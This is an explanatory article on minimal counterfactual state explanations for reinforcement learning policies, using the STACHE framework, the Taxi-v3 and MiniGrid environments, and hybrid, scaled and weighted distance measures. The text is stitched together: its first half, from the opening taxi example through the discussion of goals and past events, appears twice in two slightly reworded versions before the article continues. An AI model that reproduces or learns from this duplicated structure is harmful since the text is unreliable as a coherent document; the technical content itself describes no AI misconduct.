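# Minimal counterfactual state explanations for reinforcement learning policies

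## The question a counterfactual state answers

A minimal counterfactual state explains a single decision by a reinforcement learning agent, a program that has learned by trial and error which actions earn reward. Suppose an agent driving a simulated taxi is on the same square as its passenger, but drives north into a wall instead of picking the passenger up. We can ask for the smallest change to the situation that would make the agent act differently. The answer is a second situation, as close as possible to the first, in which the same agent chooses another action. For example, the agent might have acted differently if the taxi had been one square further south, or if the passenger had wanted to go somewhere else.

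Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) report exactly this move by an untrained neural network in *STACHE*. STACHE is their framework for explaining one decision at a time. They built it because an agent's total reward is a poor guide to its individual actions. An agent that performs well overall can still turn into a wall. A surprising action of this kind is a single-step anomaly.

### States, actions and policies

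Researchers model the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Elashkin and Grumberg write as the tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function P gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action. R is the reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

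A policy, π, is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions, so the agent may act differently on two visits to the same state. Elashkin and Grumberg assume a deterministic policy. If the policy were stochastic, the agent could take different actions in two states by chance, and one would have to compare the action probabilities, or the most probable action, in each state.

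Describing a small change to a state also requires a state with parts. A factored state is a list of separate variables, such as the taxi's row and column. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, describes the states of an MDP this way, with each state represented by a set of features that each have their own range of values. Changing one variable and leaving the rest alone gives a definite alternative to the original state. The seed state, s0, is the state whose action needs explaining, and a flip is a change in the policy's chosen action caused by a change of state. A minimal counterfactual state is a state that produces a flip and is at least as close to the seed state as any other such state.

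Finally, Elashkin and Grumberg require only black-box access, which means the developer can submit any state and see which action the policy chooses, but cannot see the network's weights. Their question therefore applies equally to a neural network, a lookup table and a set of handwritten rules.

### The taxi and the empty room

They test the method in two small environments. The first is Taxi-v3, from Gymnasium, a library of standard reinforcement learning tasks. According to the Farama Foundation's *Taxi* documentation, the world is a 5×5 grid with interior walls and four landmarks, Red, Green, Yellow and Blue. The agent must take a passenger from one landmark to another. It has six actions: drive south, north, east or west, pick up, and drop off. The agent loses one point for each step and ten for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. It gains twenty for a correct delivery, which ends the episode.

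Four factors describe the state. The taxi's row and column each run from 0 to 4, the passenger is at one of the four landmarks or in the taxi, and the destination is one of the four landmarks. That gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states, of which 404 can arise in play. Most of the other 96 states have the passenger waiting at the destination, when delivery would already have ended the episode.

In this notation the anomaly is s0 = (0, 0, 0, 2), meaning the taxi is in the top row and leftmost column, the passenger is at Red, and the destination is Yellow. Red is the top-left square, so the right action is to pick up the passenger, but the untrained network chooses north. The environment gives the agent a single integer instead of the four factors, and for this state the integer is 2. If the taxi were one row further down, with everything else the same, the integer would be 102. Similar states can have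 very different integers, which is one reason to work with factors.

A wrong action in a single state can also ruin a whole episode. Driving into a wall leaves the state unchanged, so a deterministic policy without memory chooses the same action at every later step. A taxi that starts in s0 therefore drives into the wall until the usual limit of 200 steps and ends with a score of −200.

That calculation assumes the default settings, under which the taxi always moves as directed. An earlier version of Farama Foundation's *Taxi* gives the transition probability as always 1.0. Since Gymnasium 1.2.0, users can switch on rain, which makes the taxi veer left or right of its intended direction in 20% of moves. The stuck taxi would then slip east about one time in ten. Users can also switch on a fickle passenger, who has a 30% chance of changing destination just after the first pick-up.

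The second environment, MiniGrid-Empty-Random-6x6, is even simpler. The Farama Foundation's *Empty* page describes it as an empty room with a green goal square, where the agent starts each episode at a random position. Only three of the seven actions are useful: turn left, turn right and move forward. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, between 0.1 and 1 depending on how many steps it took. Elashkin and Grumberg describe the state by the agent's position, its heading and the position of the goal. By default, though, the environment gives the agent a 7×7 array of tiles, with three numbers for each tile, along with its heading and a line of text stating the mission. Anyone querying a policy trained on these default observations has to set up the altered room first and then pass the policy the resulting observation.

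### From loan decisions to game agents

The idea came to reinforcement learning from the study of automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote about European data protection law and the disputed "right to explanation". In their standard example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Such an explanation lists the values that certain variables had and gives other values that would have produced a different result, with all other variables held constant. The ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible. Borrowing from the philosophy of counterfactuals, they describe it as the "closest possible world" in which the result differs.

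They did not think the closest world was always the most useful. It may require a change the applicant cannot make, and several different alternatives may help more than the single closest one.

*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to agents that play video games and introduced the term "counterfactual state". For an agent that takes action *a* in state *s*, a counterfactual state *s*′ differs minimally from *s* and leads the policy to choose a different action, *a*′. A longer treatment, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), gives an example from Space Invaders, where the player's ship exchanges fire with descending enemies. In the original picture the agent moves left and shoots, but when one enemy is removed,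 it moves right. The intended use was acceptance testing, in which a person watches a replay, stops at a key moment and asks for a counterfactual state to judge whether the agent responds to the relevant things on the screen.

In this version, the question includes a particular alternative *a*′, the foil action. Elashkin and Grumberg accept any action other than the original. A developer looking at the stuck taxi would probably want to know why it did not pick up the passenger, but if any other action counts, the nearest state where the action changes may just be one where the taxi drives west into a different wall.

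Olson and his co-authors used a generative neural network to create counterfactual states, which required access to the policy network's internals. Elashkin (2025) dropped that requirement and moved to discrete MDPs with factored states. In his thesis seminar at the Technion on 18 May, *Counterfactual and Robustness-Based Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, he proposed minimal counterfactual states together with robustness regions, which are connected sets of states around the seed state in which the action stays the same. The STACHE paper, written with his adviser Orna Grumberg, followed in December.

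Saulières still describes counterfactual explanations as under-represented in work on reinforcement learning, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that they have so far been used in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Taxi and MiniGrid are both settings of this kind.

### A changed state or a changed action

"Counterfactual" has two common meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. It can refer to a changed state in which the agent would act differently, or to what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action in the same state.

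Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, do the latter. Their method, COViz, runs an agent in a simulator. At each state it forces the agent to take its second-best action, then returns control to the policy for a fixed number of steps, seven in their user studies. The viewer sees the actual and alternative courses together. In their test environment, a simulated motorway, one course might show the car changing lanes while the other shows it staying in its lane. They concede that this does not explicitly answer the "why" question. The viewer has to infer the agent's preferences from the outcomes it passed up.

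For the stuck taxi, the developer would force a pick-up in s0 and then let the policy continue. If the taxi drove straight to Yellow, she would know that one wrong action had prevented the delivery, but not whether the taxi's position, the passenger or the destination had made it go north. She can learn that from a changed state that flips the action. Finding one also requires less than COViz, which needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and some ranking of the agent's actions. The search only needs the policy's chosen action in each state it tries, and does not use the transition function or the rewards.

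Other researchers also look for minimal changes, but to actions or policies rather than states. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) starts from a path that an agent has already taken and seeks the fewest action changes that would raise the expected reward to a chosen threshold, even under the least favourable model considered. *BXRL* (2026) discusses COUNTERPOL, a 2023 method by Deshmukh and colleagues that seeks the smallest policy change that would reach a target level of performance. For a driving agent that collides too often, such a change might shift probability from "faster" to "slower" whenever another car is close ahead. This suggests how to repair the agent, whereas a counterfactual state leaves the agent unchanged.

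### Goals, objectives and past events

In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that the features of the current state cannot fully explain an agent's action, so a counterfactual that changes only the state may not be enough. Unlike a loan classifier, which makes one prediction from one set of inputs, an agent acts in sequence. Its action may also depend on its goal, how it ranks competing objectives, unexpected events, or social and legal expectations.

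In their first example, an agent in a grid world must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. It may be moving right because it picked up the blue key earlier. In the other examples, a self-driving taxi takes a long route because it is on its way to collect a second passenger, and a self-driving car fails to brake because it ranks speed above safety. They grant that explanations based on state features suit tasks with a single goal, a single objective and deterministic consequences.

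These cases differ in what the policy receives as input. A deterministic policy with no memory chooses its action from the current state alone, so a past event can affect that choice only by leaving a trace in the state. In the key example, if one of the state's factors records which key the agent is carrying, the past event is already a state feature, and changing "blue" to "red" will reveal whether the action depends on it. If no factor records the key, the policy cannot take it into account, and an explanation of the action that mentions it would be false. The history may still explain how the agent reached the state.

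This is a problem in Taxi with a fickle passenger, who can change destination only after the first pick-up. It would be useful to know whether that moment has passed, but none of the four factors always shows this. A policy that reads only those factors has to act the same way in both cases.

Goals can work the same way. Gajcin and Dusparic class a simple taxi task as having several goals, since the agent must first pick up a passenger and then deliver them. But in Taxi-v3, the passenger factor shows whether pickup or delivery is next, and the destination factor gives the drop-off location. Changing either factor changes the goal, and an ordinary search over states will try both changes. So I think the test should be whether the goal is part of the input, not how many goals there are.

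## The question a counterfactual state answers

A minimal counterfactual state explains a single decision by a reinforcement learning agent, a program that has learned by trial and error which actions earn reward. Suppose such an agent drives a simulated taxi. The taxi is on the same square as its passenger, but instead of picking the passenger up, the agent drives north into a wall. A minimal counterfactual state answers the question of how little would have to be different for the agent to act otherwise. It is a second situation, as close as possible to the first, in which the same agent chooses a different action. For example, the agent might have done something else if the taxi had been one square further south, or if the passenger had wanted to go somewhere else.

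The example comes from *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025), which reports this exact move by an untrained neural network. STACHE is a framework for explaining one decision at a time. Elashkin and Grumberg built it because an agent's total reward reveals little about its individual actions. An agent that performs well overall can still turn into a wall. A surprising action of this kind is called a single-step anomaly.

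### States, actions and policies

Researchers model the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Elashkin and Grumberg write as the tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function P gives the probability of each next state for the present state and action. R is the reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

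A policy, π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, so the agent may act differently on two visits to the same state. Elashkin and Grumberg assume a deterministic policy. With a stochastic policy, the agent could choose different actions in two states by chance, so one would have to compare the action probabilities, or the most probable action, in each state.

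Defining a small change to a state also requires the state to be factored, meaning that it is a list of separate variables, such as the taxi's row and column. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a review of more than 250 papers, includes this form in its description of an MDP, where each state is represented by a set of features and each feature has its own range of values. Changing one variable and leaving the rest alone gives a definite alternative to the original state. The seed state, s0, is the state whose action needs explaining, and a flip is a change in the policy's chosen action caused by a change of state. A minimal counterfactual state is a state that produces a flip and is at least as close to the seed state as any other state that does.

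Finally, Elashkin and Grumberg require only black-box access, which means the developer can submit any state and see which action the policy chooses, but cannot see the network's weights. Their question therefore applies equally to a neural network, a lookup table and a set of handwritten rules.

### The taxi and the empty room

They test the method in two small environments. The first is Taxi-v3, from Gymnasium, a library of standard reinforcement learning tasks. According to the Farama Foundation's *Taxi* documentation, the world is a 5×5 grid with some interior walls and four landmarks (Red, Green, Yellow and Blue). A passenger waits at one landmark and wants to go to another. The agent can drive south, north, east or west, pick up the passenger, or drop the passenger off. It loses one point for each step and ten for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and it earns twenty for a correct delivery,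 which ends the episode.

The state has four factors: the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location, and the destination. Row and column each run from 0 to 4, the passenger is at one of four landmarks or in the taxi, and the destination is one of the same four landmarks. That gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states, of which 404 can occur in play. In the other 96, the passenger is already at the destination, and the episode would normally be over.

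In this notation the anomaly is s0 = (0, 0, 0, 2), meaning that the taxi is in the top row and leftmost column, the passenger is at Red, and the destination is Yellow. Red is the top-left square, so the right action is to pick up, but the untrained network chooses north. The environment encodes the four factors as one integer, which is 2 for this state. If only the taxi's row changed, from the top row to the one below, the integer would be 102. The integers are a poor measure of how similar two situations are, which is one reason to work with factors.

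A single bad step can also do more harm here than it seems to, because driving into a wall leaves the state unchanged, so a deterministic policy without memory keeps choosing the same action. A taxi that starts an episode in s0 keeps driving into the wall until the usual limit of 200 steps and ends with a score of −200.

That calculation depends on the default settings, under which the taxi always goes where the agent steers it. An earlier version of Farama Foundation's *Taxi* gives the transition probability as always 1.0. Since Gymnasium 1.2.0, users have been able to turn on rain, which makes the taxi veer to either side in 20% of moves, so the stuck taxi would move east about one time in ten. They can also turn on a fickle passenger, who has a 30% chance of changing destination just after the first pick-up.

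The second environment, MiniGrid-Empty-Random-6x6, is even simpler. The Farama Foundation's *Empty* description presents it as an empty room with a green goal square, where the agent starts each episode at a random position. Only three of the seven available actions are useful: turn left, turn right and move forward. The agent is rewarded only when it reaches the goal, with a value between 0.1 and 1 that depends on how many steps it took. Elashkin and Grumberg describe the state by the agent's position, its heading and the position of the goal. By default, however, the environment gives the agent a 7×7 array of tiles, with three numbers for each tile, along with its heading and a text description of its mission. Querying a policy trained on these default observations therefore requires setting up the altered room first and then passing the resulting observation to the policy.

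### From loan decisions to game agents

The idea came to reinforcement learning from the study of automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote about European data protection law and the disputed "right to explanation". In their standard example, an applicant who earns £30,000 does not get a loan, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Such an explanation lists the values that certain variables had and gives other values that would have produced a different result while all other variables stayed constant. Ideally, the new values differ as little as possible from the original ones. Borrowing from the philosophy of counterfactuals, they describe this minimal change as leading to the "closest possible world" in which the result differs.

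They did not think the closest world was always the most useful one. It may differ from the actual world in something the applicant cannot change, and several different alternatives may help more than the nearest one alone.

*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to agents that play video games and introduced the "counterfactual state". If an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, a counterfactual state *s*′ is one that differs minimally from *s* and in which the policy chooses a different action *a*′. A longer paper, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), gives an example from Space Invaders, where the player exchanges fire with approaching enemies. The agent moves left and shoots in the original picture, but moves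 right when one enemy is removed. The intended use was acceptance testing, in which a person watches a replay, stops at a key moment and asks for a counterfactual state to judge whether the agent responds to the relevant things on the screen.

In this version the question includes a particular alternative *a*′, the foil action. Elashkin and Grumberg accept any action other than the original one. A developer looking at the stuck taxi would probably want to know why it did not pick up the passenger, but the nearest state where the action changes may be one in which the taxi drives west into a different wall.

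Olson and colleagues created counterfactual states with a generative neural network, which required access to the policy network's internals. Elashkin's version, for discrete MDPs with factored states, doesn't need that access. Elashkin (2025) proposed minimal counterfactual states and robustness regions in his thesis seminar at the Technion on 18 May, *Counterfactual and Robustness-Based Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*. A robustness region is a connected set of states around the seed state in which the action stays the same. The STACHE paper, with his adviser Orna Grumberg as co-author, followed in December.

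Saulières still describes counterfactual explanations as under-represented in work on reinforcement learning. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that they have so far been used in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Taxi and MiniGrid are both simplified settings of this kind.

### A changed state or a changed action

"Counterfactual" has two common meanings in this literature that are easily confused. It can refer to changing the state to see where the agent would act differently, or to keeping the state and changing the action to see what would have followed.

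Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, change the action. Their method, COViz, runs an agent in a simulator and, at each state, makes it take its second-best action. The policy then resumes for a fixed number of steps, seven in their user studies. The viewer sees the actual and alternative courses together. In their test environment, a simulated motorway, the two might show the same car changing lane and staying in its lane. They concede that this does not explicitly answer the "why" question. The viewer has to infer the agent's preferences from the outcomes it passed up.

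For the stuck taxi, the developer would force a pick-up in s0 and let the policy continue with the passenger aboard. If the taxi then drove straight to Yellow, she would know that one wrong action had lost the whole fare, but not whether the taxi's position, the passenger or the destination had made it go north. A changed state can show her which of these mattered. COViz also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and some ranking of the agent's actions, whereas a search for a state that flips the action only needs to query the policy. It does not use the transition function or the rewards.

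Other methods look for minimal changes to something other than the state. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) starts from a path that an agent has already taken and seeks the fewest action changes that would raise the expected reward to a chosen threshold, even in the worst case that the model allows. *BXRL* (2026) discusses COUNTERPOL, a 2023 method by Deshmukh and colleagues that seeks the smallest change to the policy itself that would reach a target level of performance. For a driving agent that collides too often, such a method might shift probability from "faster" to "slower" whenever another car is close ahead. This kind of answer suggests how to repair the agent, whereas a counterfactual state leaves the agent unchanged.

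### Goals, objectives and past events

In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that the features of the current state cannot fully explain an agent's action, so a counterfactual that changes only the state may not be enough. Unlike a loan classifier, which makes one prediction from one set of inputs, an agent acts in sequence. Its action may also depend on its goal, how it ranks competing objectives, unexpected events, or social and legal expectations.

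They give three examples. In a grid world, an agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. If a user wonders why it is moving right, the reason may be that it picked up the blue key some time ago. A self-driving taxi takes a long route because it is on its way to collect a second passenger. A self-driving car fails to slow down because it ranks speed above safety. They grant that state features suit tasks with a single goal, a single objective and deterministic consequences.

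These cases can be distinguished by what the policy receives as input. In the key example, if the policy is deterministic and has no memory, a past event can affect its choice only by leaving a trace in the present state. If one of the state's factors records which key the agent is carrying, the past event is already a state feature, and changing "blue" to "red" will show whether the action depends on it. If nothing in the state records the key, the key cannot affect the action, and an explanation of the action that mentions it would be false, although the history may still explain how the agent reached that state.

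This is a problem in Taxi when the passenger is fickle. The passenger can change destination only after the first pick-up, so it would be useful to know whether that moment has passed, but none of the four factors records it. A policy that reads only those factors has to act the same way in both cases.

Goals can work the same way. Gajcin and Dusparic class a simple taxi task as one with several goals, since the agent must first collect a passenger and then deliver them. In Taxi-v3, however, the passenger factor determines whether the agent must collect or deliver, and the destination factor determines where to deliver. Changing either factor changes the goal, and an ordinary search over states can try both changes. So the relevant test is probably whether the goal is part of the input, rather than how many goals the task has.

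The ranking of speed and safety is harder to express as part of the state. A designer typically sets it in the reward before training, and afterwards it remains only in the policy's weights, so changing the traffic around the car doesn't change the ranking. Checking whether the car would have slowed down if safety had ranked higher requires a second policy, trained on a different reward. The objection therefore holds here. It also holds for agents whose memory carries information from one step to the next, such as those built on recurrent networks. For these agents, the developer has to count the memory as part of the input, or at least hold it fixed while she changes the rest.

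Gajcin and Dusparic also object that a single action is often the wrong thing to explain. Passengers in a self-driving car, for example, ask about the route rather than a small change in the steering angle. But they allow that explanations of single actions may suit experts and developers, and the person debugging the taxi would be a developer.

If a policy is deterministic and has no memory, its input fixes its action, so a flip supports a firm conclusion. If changing only the destination turns "north" into "west", the destination makes a difference to what the policy does in that state. This is a causal fact about the policy as a function, and establishing it requires no knowledge of how the world works. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about beliefs, with the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. This believer would have judged a Scorpio differently, whether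 or not star signs have anything to do with honesty.

A counterfactual state does not show what the agent is pursuing or how training produced the behaviour. Two policies trained on different rewards may choose the same actions in s0 and in all the states around it, and they will then have the same minimal counterfactual states. The network that drove into the wall had learned nothing and had no aim, but it still had genuine counterfactual states, since changing a single factor would make it drive west or east instead.

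## Choosing the state factors and the measure of change

Before querying the policy to search for the smallest change, a developer has to define what counts as a change by writing the state as a list of factors. She also has to choose a distance between any two such lists so that she can compare changes. Both choices affect which states are nearest.

Elashkin and Grumberg call the first step a user-defined factorization. It represents each raw state as a tuple (x₁, …, xₖ) and specifies each variable's permitted values and type. A numerical factor, such as a coordinate or a count, has values with a meaningful order. The values of a categorical factor, such as a colour, can only be compared as the same or different.

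In Taxi, row and column are numerical factors, while the passenger's location and the destination are categorical. Gymnasium numbers the passenger's locations from 0 to 4, but these numbers are arbitrary labels. If the developer declared this factor numerical, moving the passenger from Red (0) to Blue (3) would count as three times as large a change as moving them from Red to Green (1).

Wachter and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The data set coded race as 0 or 1, but their search treated it as a continuous number and returned counterfactual students whose race was 0.3 or −1.0. They fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and keeping the nearer result.

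The factors also have to determine everything the policy receives. Suppose a taxi network has an extra input that indicates rain, and the factorization leaves it out. One tuple then stands for two inputs, and the network may choose a different action for each. The developer has to either add rain as a factor or fix it at its value in the seed state.

### The hybrid distance

For the second step, Elashkin and Grumberg add up the changes in all the factors:

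d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over the numerical factors + Σ 1[xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ] over the categorical factors

The term 1[xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ] equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. This hybrid distance uses the Manhattan distance for numbers and the Hamming distance for categories. Two states at distance 1 are neighbours.

The minimal counterfactual set contains every state that flips the action at the smallest possible distance from the seed state:

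C_min(s₀, π) = argmin { d(s′, s₀) : s′ ∈ S and π(s′) ≠ π(s₀) }

The smallest distance is the flip distance, ρ*. The set often has several members. Elashkin and Grumberg's fully trained policy picks up the passenger in the taxi state s₀ = (0, 0, 0, 2), where the taxi and the passenger are both at Red and the destination is Yellow. They found that the policy's robustness region there has three states, which differ only in the destination. As the next part shows, s₀ has nine neighbours, so the policy keeps its action in two of them and changes it in the other seven. Here ρ* = 1, and those seven states are equally good answers to what would have changed the action.

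### Other factors, other neighbours

The count of nine depends on the factorization. The taxi is in a corner, so its row and column can each change by one step in only one direction. The passenger has four other possible locations and the destination has three other possible values, which gives 1 + 1 + 4 + 3 = 9.

A developer could also number the 25 squares and treat the taxi's square as one categorical factor, "cell". This describes exactly the same 500 states. But now the taxi can jump to any of 24 other squares in one change, and the seed state has 24 + 4 + 3 = 31 neighbours. The distances from s₀ change as follows:

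| State | Difference from s₀ | Separate row and column | One "cell" factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 2) | Taxi one row down | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 2) | Passenger at Green | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 2) | Taxi one row down and one column right | 2 | 1 |
| (4, 4, 0, 2) | Taxi in the opposite corner | 8 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 3, 1) | Taxi moved three steps, passenger at Blue, destination Green | 5 | 3 |

When the taxi's cell is a single factor, a taxi eight steps away counts as being as near as one a single step away. If the trained policy picks up only at Red when the passenger is waiting there, its minimal counterfactual set grows from seven states to 29. All 29 are correct, but most only repeat that the taxi has to be where the passenger is.

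Some state factors are neither categorical nor numerical. MiniGrid's agent has four headings, which Elashkin and Grumberg treat as categorical for simplicity, although they note that headings are cyclic. A half turn then counts as the same change as a quarter turn, even though the agent needs two actions to make it. Treating the headings as numbers from 0 to 3 would be worse, because headings 0 and 3 would be three apart when they differ by only a quarter turn. A cyclic distance, which counts quarter turns in the shorter direction, correctly gives 1 for a quarter turn and 2 for a half turn.

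The hybrid distance also ignores the time it takes to get from one state to another. In Taxi, a wall separates the second and third squares of the top row, so a taxi needs five moves to drive between them even though they are one unit apart. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that a measure of proximity for reinforcement learning should take time into account, because a state with similar features may take many steps to reach. The number of moves matters to a developer who is worried that the agent will soon drift into a state where it behaves differently, but not to one who only wants to know which inputs the action depends on.

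Raw pixels can be a very poor choice of state factors. Suppose a black game screen has 84 × 84 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and shows one white enemy of 8 × 8 pixels. Moving the enemy sideways by its own width turns 64 pixels black and 64 white, which gives a distance of 128 × 255 = 32,640. Brightening every black pixel by a single step, which nobody would notice, gives a distance of only about 7,000. By this measure the invisible change is less than a quarter of the size of the meaningful one, so the search will reach it first.

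Researchers call such invisible changes adversarial perturbations, which are small alterations to an image that make a classifier label it differently. Wachter and colleagues consider these a kind of counterfactual and suggest that they work because the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Elashkin and Grumberg warn that using raw pixels may make the results harder to interpret. MiniGrid's default array has a similar weakness, since it contains 147 numbers and their factorization needs only five.

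### Three meanings of "minimal"

Even after the factors are chosen, "smallest change" is ambiguous. Suppose a policy would choose a different action if the taxi were moved three rows down, or one row down and one column right, but not if it were moved any shorter distance. The second move has a smaller total change (2 against 3), but the first changes only one factor instead of two.

In a third sense, an explanation is minimal as long as every change in it is necessary. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) calls a set of changed features irreducible if no smaller part of it would also change the decision. In one of its examples, a lender's system refuses credit but would grant it if certain values were replaced with average ones. One explanation changes only the loan amount, and another changes only the applicant's income. A third changes both ends of the applicant's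 credit score range, because neither end is enough alone. All three explanations are irreducible, although the third changes two features.

Both of the taxi's moves are irreducible in this sense. If the developer undoes either half of the diagonal move, the original action returns. But this test keeps the other half at its new value. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses a stricter definition. The features in the set may take any values while the rest stay fixed, and no smaller set can change the prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still defines a contrastive explanation this way. The pair "row and column" fails this stricter test, because changing the row by three flips the action without changing the column.

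A state at the smallest hybrid distance is always irreducible. If the developer could restore one changed factor and keep the flip, that factor's term would drop out of the sum and the restored state would be nearer, so the first state could not have been the nearest. A state that changes the fewest factors is also irreducible, even under the stricter definition, but an irreducible state does not always change the fewest factors. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) illustrates this with explanations that keep a prediction unchanged. For the function "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", with all three true, fixing x₁ is enough to keep the result true. Fixing x₂ and x₃ together is also enough, but fixing only one of them is not, so the pair is irreducible without being the smallest set.

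Each meaning suits a different debugging question:

- Least total change suits the question of how close the agent was to acting differently. It's the natural choice if the developer is worried about small errors in a position reading.
- Fewest factors changed suits a suspected fault in one input. A broken sensor or a mislabelled field can report any value, so the size of the change hardly matters.
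- Irreducibility suits a comparison of two recorded states in which the agent acted differently. The developer restores one difference at a time, keeps each restoration that preserves the flip, and stops when every remaining difference is necessary.

She can also combine the first two. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) scales each factor's change to lie between 0 and 1, then defines the distance as α‖δ‖₀ + β‖δ‖₁ + γ‖δ‖∞, where δ is the list of scaled changes. The first term counts the changed factors, the second adds up the changes, and the third is the largest single change.

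Taxi's rows and columns each have a range of 4, so the straight move changes one factor by 0.75 and the diagonal move changes two by 0.25 each. If γ is 0, the straight move has a distance of α + 0.75β and the diagonal move has a distance of 2α + 0.5β. The straight move is therefore nearer when α is more than a quarter of β, so changing α or β can change which state is nearest even if the policy stays the same.

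### Scaling and weights

The hybrid distance counts a move of one row, a change of destination and a one-unit change in any other numerical factor as equal. That is tolerable in Taxi, but not if the state also includes a fuel level from 0 to 100 and a yes/no factor for the headlights. Switching the headlights would add 1 to the distance and losing five units of fuel would add 5, although a driver would barely notice the lost fuel. The developer can multiply each factor's term by a weight, or record fuel in ten levels, which has much the same effect and leaves fewer states to try.

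Karimi and colleagues divide each numerical change by the factor's range. Losing five units of fuel then counts as a change of 0.05, and switching the headlights counts as much as emptying a full tank. In Taxi, moving the taxi one row or column counts as 0.25, and changing the passenger or destination counts as 1. The minimal counterfactual set for the trained pick-up shrinks from seven states to two, one with the taxi a row down and one with the taxi a column to the right.

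Elashkin and Grumberg define neighbours as states at the smallest positive distance. After scaling, that distance is 0.25, and no step between neighbours can change the passenger or the destination, so the 500 states split into 20 separate grids. A developer who adds weights should therefore define a neighbour as a state with one elementary change, and search in order of total cost.

Wachter and colleagues account for how much each factor varies in a data set by dividing its change by its median absolute deviation, the median distance of its values from their median. In the law school example, they asked what would give each student an average predicted score. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0. With unscaled squared differences, the nearest counterfactual student had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Another student's counterfactual had an impossible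 grade average of −1.6. When they used the median-based scaling and added absolute differences, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and only the exam score fell, to 34.0.

This method is harder to use with a reinforcement learning agent. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that it requires the training data, so it doesn't work for someone who can only query the model. Gajcin and Dusparic add that reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of a training set. The developer could record the states an agent visits, but then the scale would depend on the agent's habits. If a taxi always refuels early, its recorded fuel level hardly varies, so a half-empty tank counts as a very large change. A yes/no factor that has the same value in more than half the records has a median absolute deviation of zero, so the formula divides by zero.

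Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object to scaling features by their spread, even when there are data to measure it, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019). One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's data make it $10,000, so the two lenders could explain similar refusals differently. Barocas and colleagues recommend basing the scale on something outside the data, such as how hard a change would be for the applicant.

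A developer can base the weights on her own outside references, such as the error of a sensor or the number of moves a change would take. She should report the weights with the result and, ideally, repeat the search with different ones. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests the counterfactual explanations that language models give for their own answers, and reports one model's results under several distance functions, including the median-based one.

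### Fixed factors and linked factors

Some factors should not change, such as age or country of origin in advice to a loan applicant. Gajcin and Dusparic note that in reinforcement learning the rules of the environment can also fix a factor. If the goal cannot move, they consider it useless to tell a user that the agent would have turned had the goal been elsewhere.

That is sound advice for someone who has to act on the explanation, but a developer may want the opposite. Moving the goal directly tests whether the agent responds to it, and Elashkin and Grumberg's MiniGrid factors allow this. Fixing a factor removes candidate states, so the flip distance either increases or stays the same.

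Fixing every factor except one is also useful. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual in which race stays the same is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because a nearest state shows only some of the factors a decision depends on. Likewise, the destination may matter in s₀ even if it doesn't appear in the minimal counterfactual set. To find out, the developer has to hold the other three factors fixed and try the other three destinations.

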